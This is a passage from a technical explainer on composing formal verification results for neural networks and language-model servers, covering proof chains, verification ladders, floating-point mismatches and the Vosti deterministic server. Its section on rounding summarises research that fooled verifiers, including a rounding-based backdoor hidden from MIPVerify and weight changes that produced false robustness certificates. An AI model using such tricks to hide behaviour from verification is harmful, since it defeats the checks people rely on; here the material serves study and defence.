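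Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network file, to check that the Agda proof uses the same weights that Marabou verified. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new file. Storing Marabou's result also saves time, since Agda may check a proof several times a minute and can read the result instead of running Marabou again. The hash only identifies the file that Marabou verified, so the engineers must still make sure that the car loads that file.

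**The same units and preprocessing.** The crosswind network doesn't receive metres. The software first converts each reading x to (x + 4) / 8, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. In Marabou's queries, the limits of ±3.25 appear as 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the upper limit on the controller becomes:

y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ < 5.25

where y is the network's output and z₀ and z₁ are the converted readings. Few people would recognise this as a statement about a car on a road, which is why Vehicle generates it from the version in metres.

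The generated files can still disagree. In the appendix, the Agda, Isabelle and Imandra files contain (x + 4) / 8, but the Rocq file contains x + 4 / 8, which adds a half to the reading under Rocq's usual order of operations. The missing brackets may be only a printing error, but if the real file also lacks them, the Rocq theorem describes a car whose network receives different inputs from the ones Marabou checked.

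**The same arithmetic.** Vehicle treats the network's calculations as exact, whereas the deployed network rounds. The next section covers the consequences.

Some assumptions of a system-level theorem have to be established separately. The crosswind theorem assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25 metres, and tests of the sensor or a monitor must establish this bound. The car-following study lists its assumptions about the surrounding software in a formula. These include that the software applies the acceleration matching the network's highest output and keeps correct time. Writing the assumptions down gives engineers a list to check, but it doesn't show that any of them is true.

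### The 8-bit example as one chain

The composition rule also works for the dot product. The fast kernel takes the place of the network, and Φ is the claim that every dot product the server computes equals the exact integer sum. The property ψ requires the kernel to return the exact sum if n is at most 65,793 and, on an older processor, no activation exceeds 127. The system proof shows that the server calls the kernel only under those conditions. The server rejects longer layers when it loads the model and uses the reference loop when an activation is too large.

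An engineer can therefore rewrite the fast kernel and repeat only the proof of ψ. Retraining doesn't affect this chain, because its proofs cover every possible 8-bit weight.

Putting the pieces together reveals a gap. The loop invariant from the earlier section limits the size of the running total but doesn't show that the total is correct. A loop that skipped the last term would also satisfy it. The proof needs a second invariant:

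sₖ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₖwₖ

Both sides are zero at the start, and each step adds the same product to both. The original invariant ensures that the addition doesn't wrap around. Together, the two invariants prove that the reference loop returns the exact sum.

The table shows the complete chain and an error that could occur if each link were missing while the others held.

| Link | What it establishes | Possible error without it |
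|---|---|---|
| Length check at loading | Every layer has n ≤ 65,793 | The 65,794-term input gives a positive result instead of a negative one |
| Proof of the reference loop | For these lengths, the reference returns the exact sum | Both versions skip the last term and still agree |
| Activation check | On older processors, the fast version runs only when activations are at most 127 | Activations 255, 255 with weights 127, 127 give 32,767 instead of 64,770 |
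| Equivalence proof | Under these conditions, the fast version matches the reference | The fast version drops the last term when n is odd |
| Trusted compiler, build and processor | The running program behaves like the verified source | The release build leaves out the length check |

The chain combines two runtime checks, two proofs and a set of trusted tools, and strengthening one of these can't make up for the absence of another.

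### Verification ladders

Some projects instead give each component a level based on the strongest method applied to it. One example is provable-contracts, a Rust library and command-line tool from the software developer PAIML. PAIML's *Provable Contracts (CB-1200 to CB-1214)* describes how the tool turns equations from research papers into numerical kernels. An engineer writes a contract for each kernel, and the tool generates tests, harnesses for bounded checking with Kani, and theorem statements for Lean.

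microGPT, a small educational language model, has one of these contracts. PAIML's *Verification Ladder* reports its status:

| Level | Method | Obligations met |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Property tests | 7 of 7 |
| L3 | Bounded model checking | 7 of 7 |
| L4 | Lean proofs | 7 of 7 |
| L5 | Lean proofs, with the contract fully bound to the code | pending |

The score of 7 out of 7 means that the model meets every obligation in its contract. The contract's author decided what to include, so a full score does not show that the model is almost completely verified. The Lean file contains six theorems, which cover the number of parameters, two properties of the training algorithm and the structure of the tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces). PAIML's description lists no theorem about attention or the model's output.

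The level also doesn't show which object a method examined. At L3, Lean evaluates concrete arithmetic and structural facts, whereas Kani would explore the Rust code. The L4 theorems are statements in Lean, so they apply to the running program only if the Rust code matches them. L5 is meant to establish that match, but it is still pending. Even L5 might not prove the match, because PAIML describes binding as a record, enforced at build time, of which function implements which equation.

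The labels also vary between documents. A Lean proof is L4 for microGPT but L5 in the general scheme, where L4 means Kani. On a separate enforcement scale, L3 means a build script combined with tests.

A more basic problem is that each level describes a single component, while the errors in the previous table come from how components fit together. In the activation-range mismatch described earlier, the converter and the fast kernel could both reach the highest level through Lean proofs, yet together they would still give wrong sums on an older processor. A runtime check between them would fix the problem, although it would rank below either proof.

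Ladders are more useful for managing work on a large collection of code. PAIML counts 660 bindings between contracts and functions across 33 repositories, and found contract checks where the code calls those functions in 62.3% of cases. Its tool lists the gaps and suggests which to close first. It also rejects changes written by autonomous AI agents if nothing stronger than human review supports them. According to PAIML's *The L0..L5 Verification Ladder*, a component can't be rated L5 while its Lean proof contains "sorry", which marks a missing step. The guide recommends L5 for cryptographic code and consensus protocols, where one counterexample could be catastrophic.

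## Mismatches of arithmetic, translation and specification between levels

Verification results can each be true and still fail to support a claim about the whole system, because they describe slightly different things. A proof may treat a network's numbers as exact while the program rounds them. The program and the verifier may read the weights in different layouts. A theorem may also state something other than what its readers believe. Every check passes in these cases, so engineers have to look for the fault in how the results are combined.

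### Rounding that the proof leaves out

The overflow proof for the 8-bit dot product covers up to 65,793 terms in a 32-bit integer accumulator. Suppose an engineer moves the code to a processor that accumulates in 32-bit floating point. The proof still holds for the integer code, but it does not cover this version. The floating-point format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, but just above that it represents only the even ones. With 514 terms, no partial sum can exceed 514 × 32,640 = 16,776,960 in magnitude, so the result is still exact. With 515 terms, it can be wrong. If 514 of the products are 255 × −128 and the last is 255 × −127, the true sum is −16,809,345 and the program returns −16,809,344.

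A small rounding error rarely matters by itself, but a network verifier sets an exact boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and an attacker can search near it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this to MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, meaning one designed to return a proof or a counterexample for every query. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels to try to change it. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which paired 64 images with five ways of computing the same convolutions in PyTorch. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

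CROWN, the bounding method described earlier, resisted this attack because its bounds are looser. It verified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to fool it.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used floating-point rounding to hide a backdoor from the verifier MIPVerify. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0. One neuron in their network computed this sum. The running network added the 1 last, but MIPVerify's solvers behaved as if the neuron always gave 0. The neuron controlled the backdoor, which moved the network's answer to the next digit when the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

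For a network with a backdoor, MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same figure as without the backdoor, when the correct figure was 100%. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but in a simpler version of the network the researchers spread a similar weight over 50 layers whose weights averaged about 2.

Zombori and colleagues also found that they could defend against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This disables the backdoor permanently about half the time. In a trial where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. They expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

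Such a switch can also make a network behave differently on different machines, because the machines may add numbers in different orders. George and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Szász and colleagues for the general point that soundness for the real-valued network does not ensure soundness for the deployed one.

MIPVerify itself rounds, so one might hope that an exact verifier would solve the problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. It accepts an input x if:

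m(x) > Lε

The margin m(x) is the winning score minus a competing score, and the test must pass for every competing score. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, and ε is the largest distance to cover.

On ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard distances, which are at least 0.14, a search of the certified test images found none. Such accidental failures are therefore probably rare in 32-bit networks.

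An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding errors much more effectively. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This hardly changes what the network computes in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the accepted images. Similar changes to classifiers for clothing and for small colour photographs gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

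### A margin that covers the rounding

A classifier with one input, x, illustrates both the attack and a remedy. It answers "yes" if its margin m = x is above zero, but it computes the margin as (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change the sum by up to 0.03125. The subtraction adds no further error. The margin's Lipschitz constant is L = 1, and the robustness guarantee must cover input changes of up to ε = 0.3.

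For x = 0.32 the exact check passes, since 0.32 > 0.3. But the input 0.02 is within 0.3 of x, and the program rounds 1,000,000.02 to 1,000,000, which gives a computed margin of 0. The answer therefore changes, and the certificate is false. A larger L would not fix the check in general. The inputs 0.0312 and 0.0313 give margins of 0 and 0.0625, and the margins of even closer pairs can differ by the same amount.

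Murray's check subtracts the possible rounding errors as well:

m̂(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin the program computes, E₁ bounds its error at x, and E₂ bounds the error at every input within ε of x. The argument uses E₁ to relate the computed margin at x to the exact one, L to relate the exact margins at x and the nearby input, and E₂ to relate the exact margin at the nearby input to the computed one. In the example, E₁ = E₂ = 0.03125.

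- For x = 0.32, the program computes 0.3125. The result is 0.3125 − 0.3 − 0.0625 = −0.05, so the check rejects the input.
- For x = 0.4, the program computes 0.375. The result is 0.375 − 0.3 − 0.0625 = 0.0125, so the check accepts it. The lowest input to cover is 0.1, for which the program computes 0.125, and the answer is still "yes".

Murray bounds the error of a full network layer by layer, for any order of addition, and checks that nothing overflows. This method rejected every false certificate from the attacks, but also some correct ones. The share of test images certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% for the colour photographs. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the share for the photographs to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

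The method's theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines with no such proof. Murray validated it by comparing its outputs with those of the earlier verified certifier and by careful review.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger distance than the one claimed, such as checking 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because an attacker can design the network to enlarge the effect of rounding. They suggest restricting the network's numbers to a grid instead. If the rounding error is always less than half a grid step, rounding the result to the nearest grid point removes the error. The dot product already has whole-number inputs, so its grid step is 1. The 515-term sum fails because its error is a full step.

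Another option is to model the arithmetic bit by bit. TorchLean includes such a model of 32-bit floating point, written in Lean. It is slow for large computations. In one experiment on training a controller, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with this model. Engineers still have to show that the hardware behaves like the model. They also need to know the exact sequence of operations, and Manino and colleagues note that exchange formats such as ONNX do not fully specify it.

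### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers analyse an exported copy of a network. George and colleagues describe how an exporter that records one run captures only the operations in that run. If the model handles long inputs in a separate branch and the recorded input was short, the exported graph lacks that branch, so a proof about the graph does not cover the model's behaviour on long inputs.

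Weights can also keep their values but be read in the wrong order. Suppose a layer has the weights 1, 2 in its first row and 3, 4 in its second. For the input (1, 0), it outputs (1, 3). A program that reads the stored sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 as columns instead of rows outputs (1, 2). Both matrices are 2 by 2, so checking the dimensions does not detect the error.

Preprocessing can make a proof cover far fewer images than intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an image's label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale, and gives the verifier a distance of 2/255. The program first scales the colours to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts an average and divides by 0.25, but the exported graph starts after this preprocessing. The distance then corresponds to half a colour step, and since stored colours are whole steps, the proof covers only the original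 image.

*Why Verification Matters*, a chapter of LeanDojo's TorchLean guide, describes how a framework may receive predictions as a column and correct answers as a plain list during training, and expand both to the same shape without warning. With three predictions, it then computes nine differences instead of three. Training still appears to progress, but it optimizes a different objective from the one in the specification.

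The guide recommends stating results in the form "checked artifact + named boundary assumptions ⟹ claim about the model". TorchLean's project description, also by LeanDojo, distinguishes what is proved, checked or assumed:

- **Proved:** Lean has a theorem that covers a whole class of cases, such as the correctness of interval bounds for supported operations.
- **Checked:** a program has examined one particular object, such as the certificate for one network and one region of inputs.
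- **Assumed:** the result depends on a stated condition that Lean does not establish, such as a GPU kernel agreeing with the definition of its operation.

George and colleagues list the preconditions for the last of these, including the array dimensions, number format, memory layout, rounding mode and order of addition. If engineers have tested but not proved a kernel's agreement, TorchLean still records it as an assumption. For the dot product, recording the assumption that the accumulator is a 32-bit integer would have exposed the problem when the engineer moved the code to floating point.

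Hashes can help tie a proof to the deployed system. Besides the network file, which Vehicle already hashes, engineers can hash the exported graph, the preprocessing code and the compiled kernels. The server can then recompute the hashes at start-up and exit if any has changed.

A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same, but not that the program interprets them the same way. In the transposed-weights example, the file is unchanged, so its hash matches. The server should therefore also compare its configuration, including the number format, layout and library versions, with the one the proof assumes. Murray avoided running the test networks in TensorFlow because its 32-bit code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theorem does not allow. The server can also run a few inputs with known answers. The input (1, 0) reveals the transposed weights, but an input of zeros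 would not.

Checking a result against a known answer is harder when rounding varies between machines. *TAO* (2025) gives each operation its own tolerance, based on theoretical error bounds and measured errors. Whoever runs the model uses hashes to commit to its intermediate results, so a dispute about the final answer can be narrowed down to a single operation.

Engineers can also remove some translation steps by proving properties of the compiled program instead of the source code, an approach discussed in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Such proofs do not depend on the compiler or on a model of the programming language, but they still depend on models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs.

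### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions. It does not check whether the formal model represents the program or whether the specification expresses what people want, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*, an analysis from the company Runtime Verification. These questions matter more when a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two.

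One machine-written TLA+ model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, stored the votes each server received in a set, so old votes remained, whereas the real code overwrites them. The model came from the same benchmark as the earlier Etcd example. On that benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

Tolmach and Klaus give a subtler example of a failed specification, taken from FaithformBench (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), which tests systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. One system, Kimina, was given the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. Since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the condition is never met, and Lean accepts a proof of the false step. All the specially trained translators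 in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that handled correct statements best made the most.

A proof about the dot product could have a similar fault. If a model of the reference loop uses Lean's unlimited integers for the accumulator, an engineer can prove that the model returns the exact sum for every n, including the 65,794-term input on which the real program overflows.

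Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing, which runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Random inputs would almost certainly miss this overflow, so an engineer should also run the model on the known failing input and confirm that it gives the same wrong answer as the program.

Keles argues that these difficulties make the label "formally verified" hard to verify. People need to review the definitions, the model and the prover behind a machine-checked proof, though not the proof itself, because a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. A bug report is easier to judge because it concerns one case that a person can reproduce. Peer review and years of use gave people reason to trust early projects such as CompCert. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far more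 than such review can handle. Keles wants developers to state which properties they verified, what they proved and what they trusted.

The proposal is sensible, but the title overstates the problem, because a statement can be much shorter than its proof. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reviewers compared its final statement and definitions with those in Lean's standard mathematics library and ran independent checkers on the proof, so they did not have to read every intermediate step. This worked because the library already contained an agreed statement of the hypothesis. A language-model server or a car controller usually has no such statement, so Keles's concern applies more strongly to software.

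### An audit of Lean proofs

ProofVMM, a method for auditing formal claims, gives each claim a technical level from 0 to 4, which measures how complete the proof is, and a separate credited level, which also depends on whether the formal statement matches the original claim. Mickus and Petkevičius applied it to ten projects on a shared platform that all aimed to prove that computers can multiply large integers in fewer than about n log n steps.

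The platform marked five of the ten as "Proved". Three of these establish their full claims. The other two are correct but cover only fixed constants, which the label doesn't show. Only one auditor compared the statements, and the study relied on the platform's own record that the proofs had passed, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Mickus also worked with an AI agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on one of the open projects. The agent produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the main target closer. It spent several turns on lemmas for the wrong data layout. It also wrote 12 to the power 1/7, but Lean evaluated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1.

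AI reviewers could reduce the work of such audits, but they are not yet reliable enough to do them alone. According to figures Mickus and Petkevičius cite from LeanTrail, a tool that compares papers with Lean code, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as complete were in fact weakened. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correctly formalised items.

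### What formalising finds anyway

Writing a formal model can expose faults even without a proof of correctness. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

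Tolmach and Klaus consider these results real and useful. Formalising a program forces its author to decide questions that the code may leave vague, such as whether memory allocation can fail or which operations are indivisible. An unfaithful model is also less of a problem when the aim is to find bugs, because a fault that an engineer can reproduce in the real program is real whatever mistakes the model contains. A proof has no such independent test, and the 16 fixes do not show how many faults remain.

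### Mismatches and checks

| Mismatch | Levels it separates | How it shows itself | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers in the proof, rounded ones in the program | Network equations and running program | A certified input changes class after a permitted alteration | Margin check that includes rounding errors |
| Integer accumulator replaced by floating point | Source code and hardware version | The dot product can be wrong from 515 terms | Comparison on large odd sums, or a limit of 514 terms |
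| Export leaves out a branch | Model code and exported graph | Outputs differ only for some kinds of input | Test inputs that use every branch |
| Different weight file | Verified and deployed network | Often no visible sign | Hash comparison at loading |
| Transposed weights | Stored file and program that reads it | Correct dimensions, wrong outputs | Inputs with known answers |
| Missing preprocessing | Network proof and whole program | The proof covers smaller changes than intended | Property stated in the units of the original input |
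| Different library or rounding settings | Assumed and actual configuration | Results vary between machines | Configuration check at start-up |
| Unfaithful model | Source code and formal model | The proof passes but the program fails | Differential fuzzing and known failing inputs |
| Condition that nothing satisfies | Formal statement and intended claim | A false claim has a valid proof | An example that meets every condition |
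| Narrower claim than the label suggests | Formal statement and published result | "Proved" refers to a special case | Comparison with the original claim or a trusted statement |

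## A language-model server proved deterministic at two levels

Jianxing Qin and colleagues at Duke University built and verified Vosti, a language-model server. Their paper, *Vosti*, proves that a request gets the same numerical results regardless of how the server schedules its work. One proof covers the scheduling and memory code, another covers the numerical kernels, and a set of contracts connects the two.

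### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes logits, one score for every token that could come next. A sampler then uses these scores to pick the next token. If the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

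The GPU itself behaved deterministically. Repeating one matrix product 1,000 times on the same data gave the same bits every time. But the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and servers change that order for three ordinary reasons.

One source of nondeterminism is batching. A server processes several requests together to use the GPU more efficiently, and many kernels split their sums differently depending on the number of rows. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

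Another is chunking. Before generating anything, the server processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. It may split a long prompt into chunks so that other requests don't have to wait. In the next stage, decode, it usually processes one new token at a time. A kernel can therefore process the same token position alone or alongside thousands of others.

The third is the reuse of intermediate values. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that later tokens need. The server stores them in the KV cache and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. If a kernel handles keys in blocks of 32, it uses four blocks for 128 tokens when none are cached. If 80 are cached and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest, which groups the additions differently.

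*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of cache reuse by sending requests one at a time. It used 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and probability. Turning reuse on changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks for a 16-bit Qwen model and 82.5% for a four-bit version. On separate mathematics problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

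The main harm is therefore to reproducibility. A developer may be unable to recreate a faulty answer. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, auditors who recompute a server's outputs have to accept approximate matches, which a dishonest operator can exploit. Reinforcement learning is also harmed, because one program often generates the answers while another recomputes their probabilities, and the two programs may compute different values.

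### What deterministic means

Qin and colleagues define determinism for the whole server. Let W be the model's weights, number formats and everything else in the hardware and software that can affect the results. For a request r, view(r) is the sequence of outputs the server has produced for it so far. Each output consists of the full list of logits and the chosen token. The view leaves out other requests and when the outputs appeared.

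A server is deterministic if, for any two runs with the same W and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (such as the random seed):

view(r₁) ≤ view(r₂) or view(r₂) ≤ view(r₁)

Here ≤ means "is the beginning of, or equal to". If one run has produced 200 tokens and the other 150, the first 150 outputs must agree in every bit. This is stricter than requiring the same text, because two runs can choose the same token from slightly different logits. Batches and caches aren't part of the definition, so it applies to servers of any design.

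### Production modes that failed the tests

The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang offer modes meant to make results repeatable. Qin and colleagues tested these modes and Vosti on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. In the prefill–decode test, a server generated 128 tokens after each of three prompts. A separate server then processed the same prompts and partial answers as if they were new input, which gave 384 pairs of logits to compare. The table shows how many pairs matched in every bit. FA3 is the attention library FlashAttention 3, and Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels.

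| Model | Server mode | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
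| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

SGLang's Triton mode matched only 3 of 384 prefill–decode pairs on Llama because it uses different numerical algorithms for the two stages. On Gemma, some failures came from layers that attend only to recent tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether these layers need a special mask. The result also changes how the kernel divides its work, so a long request can change the results of a short one in the same batch.

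These results don't necessarily contradict the developers' own tests. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the Triton kernels as compatible with chunking and cache reuse. But the test suite described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) counts distinct outputs, so it can miss small changes in the logits, which usually leave the chosen token the same. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guarantees only that results won't depend on batch size or order. It describes the mode as beta, and its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues also present the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily as bugs.

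### The engine proof

Vosti's engine schedules requests, manages the cache and calls the kernels. Qin and colleagues wrote it in Rust and verified it with Verus. The proof treats each kernel K as an unknown function f_K and assumes only that f_K gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it involves no floating-point arithmetic.

Let h be a request's history, meaning its prompt and the tokens generated so far. The proof chains the functions f_K to define Forward(W, h), the logits that the model would produce for h starting from an empty cache. The aim is to show that the server always outputs exactly these logits. Since Forward depends only on W and h, batching, chunking and cache reuse can't affect the result.

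The central invariant is that every cached value equals the one computed afresh:

cache[slot(p)] = f_KV(W, h, p)

Here slot(p) is the place in memory that holds the key and value for position p, and f_KV(W, h, p) is what the model would compute for that position from an empty cache. Other invariants require the server's records to be consistent and prevent one request from overwriting another's data. Let Inv(E, W) mean that all of them hold in engine state E. Verus proves that for every step from E to E′:

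Inv(E, W) → Inv(E′, W), and every output's logits equal Forward(W, h)

Suppose each word is one token, each page of the cache holds two tokens, and the server receives the prompts "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off".

1. The cache starts empty, so the invariant holds.
2. The server processes the first prompt and stores "the cat" in page 7 and "sat down" in page 2. The kernel contracts guarantee that these values equal freshly computed ones.
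3. When the second prompt arrives, the server finds page 7 and checks that its tokens match exactly. By the invariant, the page already holds the values that the second request needs. The server computes only "ran off" and writes the results to a private page, page 9.
4. After the first request ends, the server may delete page 2, but it must keep page 7 as long as page 9 depends on it. Deleting page 2 leaves the other values unchanged.

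The design makes these steps easier to prove. The server never changes a shared page. It uses hashes to find candidate pages quickly but also compares the actual tokens, so two texts with the same hash can't cause a wrong match. It looks up reusable pages before registering the ones the current step will fill, so no request can read a page before it is filled.

A second induction covers the generated text. Two requests with the same history and sampler state get the same logits, so the sampler picks the same token for both and moves to the same new state. Their histories remain equal, and the same argument applies to the next token.

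The kinds of faults these invariants exclude occur in practice. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 past cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang and found eight new problems. In one vLLM bug, the scheduler moved a request's writing position back into a shared page and overwrote text that other requests were using. In an SGLang bug, the server freed a page that the cache still pointed to, and another request then filled it with different data. Ordinary memory checkers miss such errors because every access stays within one large, valid region of GPU memory.

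KVGuard detects them at run time by recording which requests may use each page and which entries the server has written. It increased the time per generated token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Cheong and colleagues intend it for use during development. Unlike Vosti's proof, it can be added to existing servers, but it detects only violations that occur while it is running.

### Comparing two runs of a matrix product

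The engine proof assumes that a request's row in a batch gets the same result as it would alone. Qin and colleagues wrote a separate analyser to prove this from the kernels' Triton code. It compares two invocations of the same kernel and proves a relational contract, a statement that relates the inputs and outputs of both.

A matrix-product kernel multiplies activations a, with M rows and K columns, by weights b to give an output c. Each row of a belongs to one token. Let L be an invocation on a whole batch and R an invocation on a single row. The contract for row x of the batch is:

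if a_L[x] = a_R[0] and b_L = b_R, then c_L[x] = c_R[0]

All three equalities are bitwise. The other rows of the batch can contain anything.

The kernel divides the output into tiles. For each tile it starts with an accumulator S = 0 and repeats S ← S + AₖBₖ, where Aₖ and Bₖ are successive sections of the activations and weights. Suppose the tiles are 16 rows high, K is 4,096, and each section covers 64 terms. Counting rows from zero, the token in row 37 of a batch of 50 is in row 5 of the third tile. When the same token runs alone, it is in row 0 of the first tile. The proof takes four steps.

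1. Both accumulator rows start at zero.
2. Both loops take 4,096 / 64 = 64 steps, in the same order.
3. If the two rows agree before a step, they agree after it, because the kernel applies the same instruction to the same activations and weights.
4. After 64 steps the rows still agree, and the kernel stores both.

The SMT solver Z3 checks details such as whether the analyser has paired the right tiles, whether the loops have the same range, and whether the contract covers every input that affects the selected row.

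The analyser assumes that the same operations on the same numbers round in the same way, wherever the row sits in its tile, so it doesn't need to model rounding. This lets Vosti establish bitwise equality, whereas the kernel checkers Volta and *LARK* treat numbers as exact.

The argument would fail for a kernel that handled small batches by splitting the 4,096 products evenly among four processor cores and then adding the four partial sums. Many libraries do this for speed. Vosti instead sets its tile sizes based on the dimensions of the weights, which never change while the server runs.

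This rule excludes some safe choices. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that changing the section length often leaves 16-bit matrix products identical, because the same instructions still feed the accumulator in the same order. Vosti's analyser would reject such a pair of kernels because their loops have different lengths. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares compiled kernels, and in tests on 51,152 kernel configurations, every match it certified held on the hardware. A server could use a similar checker to switch safely between fast kernels, which Vosti doesn't yet do.

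### Why attention needs an extra argument

In attention, each token combines the keys and values of the tokens up to and including its own position. The kernel goes through the keys in tiles and uses a mask to exclude later positions. As it goes, it updates the largest score so far, the sum of the weights, and the weighted sum of the values.

If each key tile covers 16 positions, decoding the token at position 20 takes two loop steps, because the cache holds positions 0 to 20. During prefill, the kernel might process 64 tokens together, and the loop then takes four steps because the later tokens need them. The analyser therefore can't simply pair the decode steps with the prefill steps.

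The analyser therefore also tracks some of the values. For position 20, the third and fourth tiles contain only later positions, so the mask excludes them. Vosti's kernel explicitly keeps the old running values whenever the mask excludes an entire tile for a row. The analyser proves that the two extra steps leave every bit unchanged, then pairs the other two steps as before.

vLLM's Triton kernel shows why the explicit instruction matters. A fully masked tile can change its largest score so far from −∞ to 0. If all the visible scores turn out to be negative, the kernel then subtracts 0 from them instead of their true maximum. This can change how the results round.

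Partly masked tiles could also make prefill and decode give different results. The second tile covers positions 16 to 31, so positions 21 to 31 are masked. The kernel gives them a weight of zero but still multiplies that weight by their values, which are those of later tokens during prefill and zeros during decode. Zero times any finite number is zero, but zero times infinity is "not a number", so the prefill result would change if a later token's value had overflowed to infinity.

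The proof therefore assumes that all these values are finite, and Vosti doesn't check this at run time. The assumption is usually reasonable because BF16, the 16-bit format used in the tests, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit floating point. Checking each value once, as the server writes it to the cache, would turn the assumption into a runtime assertion.

### Where the two proofs meet

The two proofs are connected through f_K. The engine proof shows that each kernel call receives the right logical input, and the kernel proof shows that the selected output depends only on that input. Verus checks that each call meets the kernel's conditions, then accepts the result without rechecking the kernel proof.

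The contracts therefore exist both as comments in the Triton code and as statements in Verus, and people have to make sure that the two agree. If the Triton contract covered rows with x < M and the Verus version allowed x ≤ M, both proofs could pass while one row had no proof. The proofs also describe arrays differently: the engine proof refers to a token's logical position and the kernel proof to places in memory. The match between these descriptions is another trusted step.

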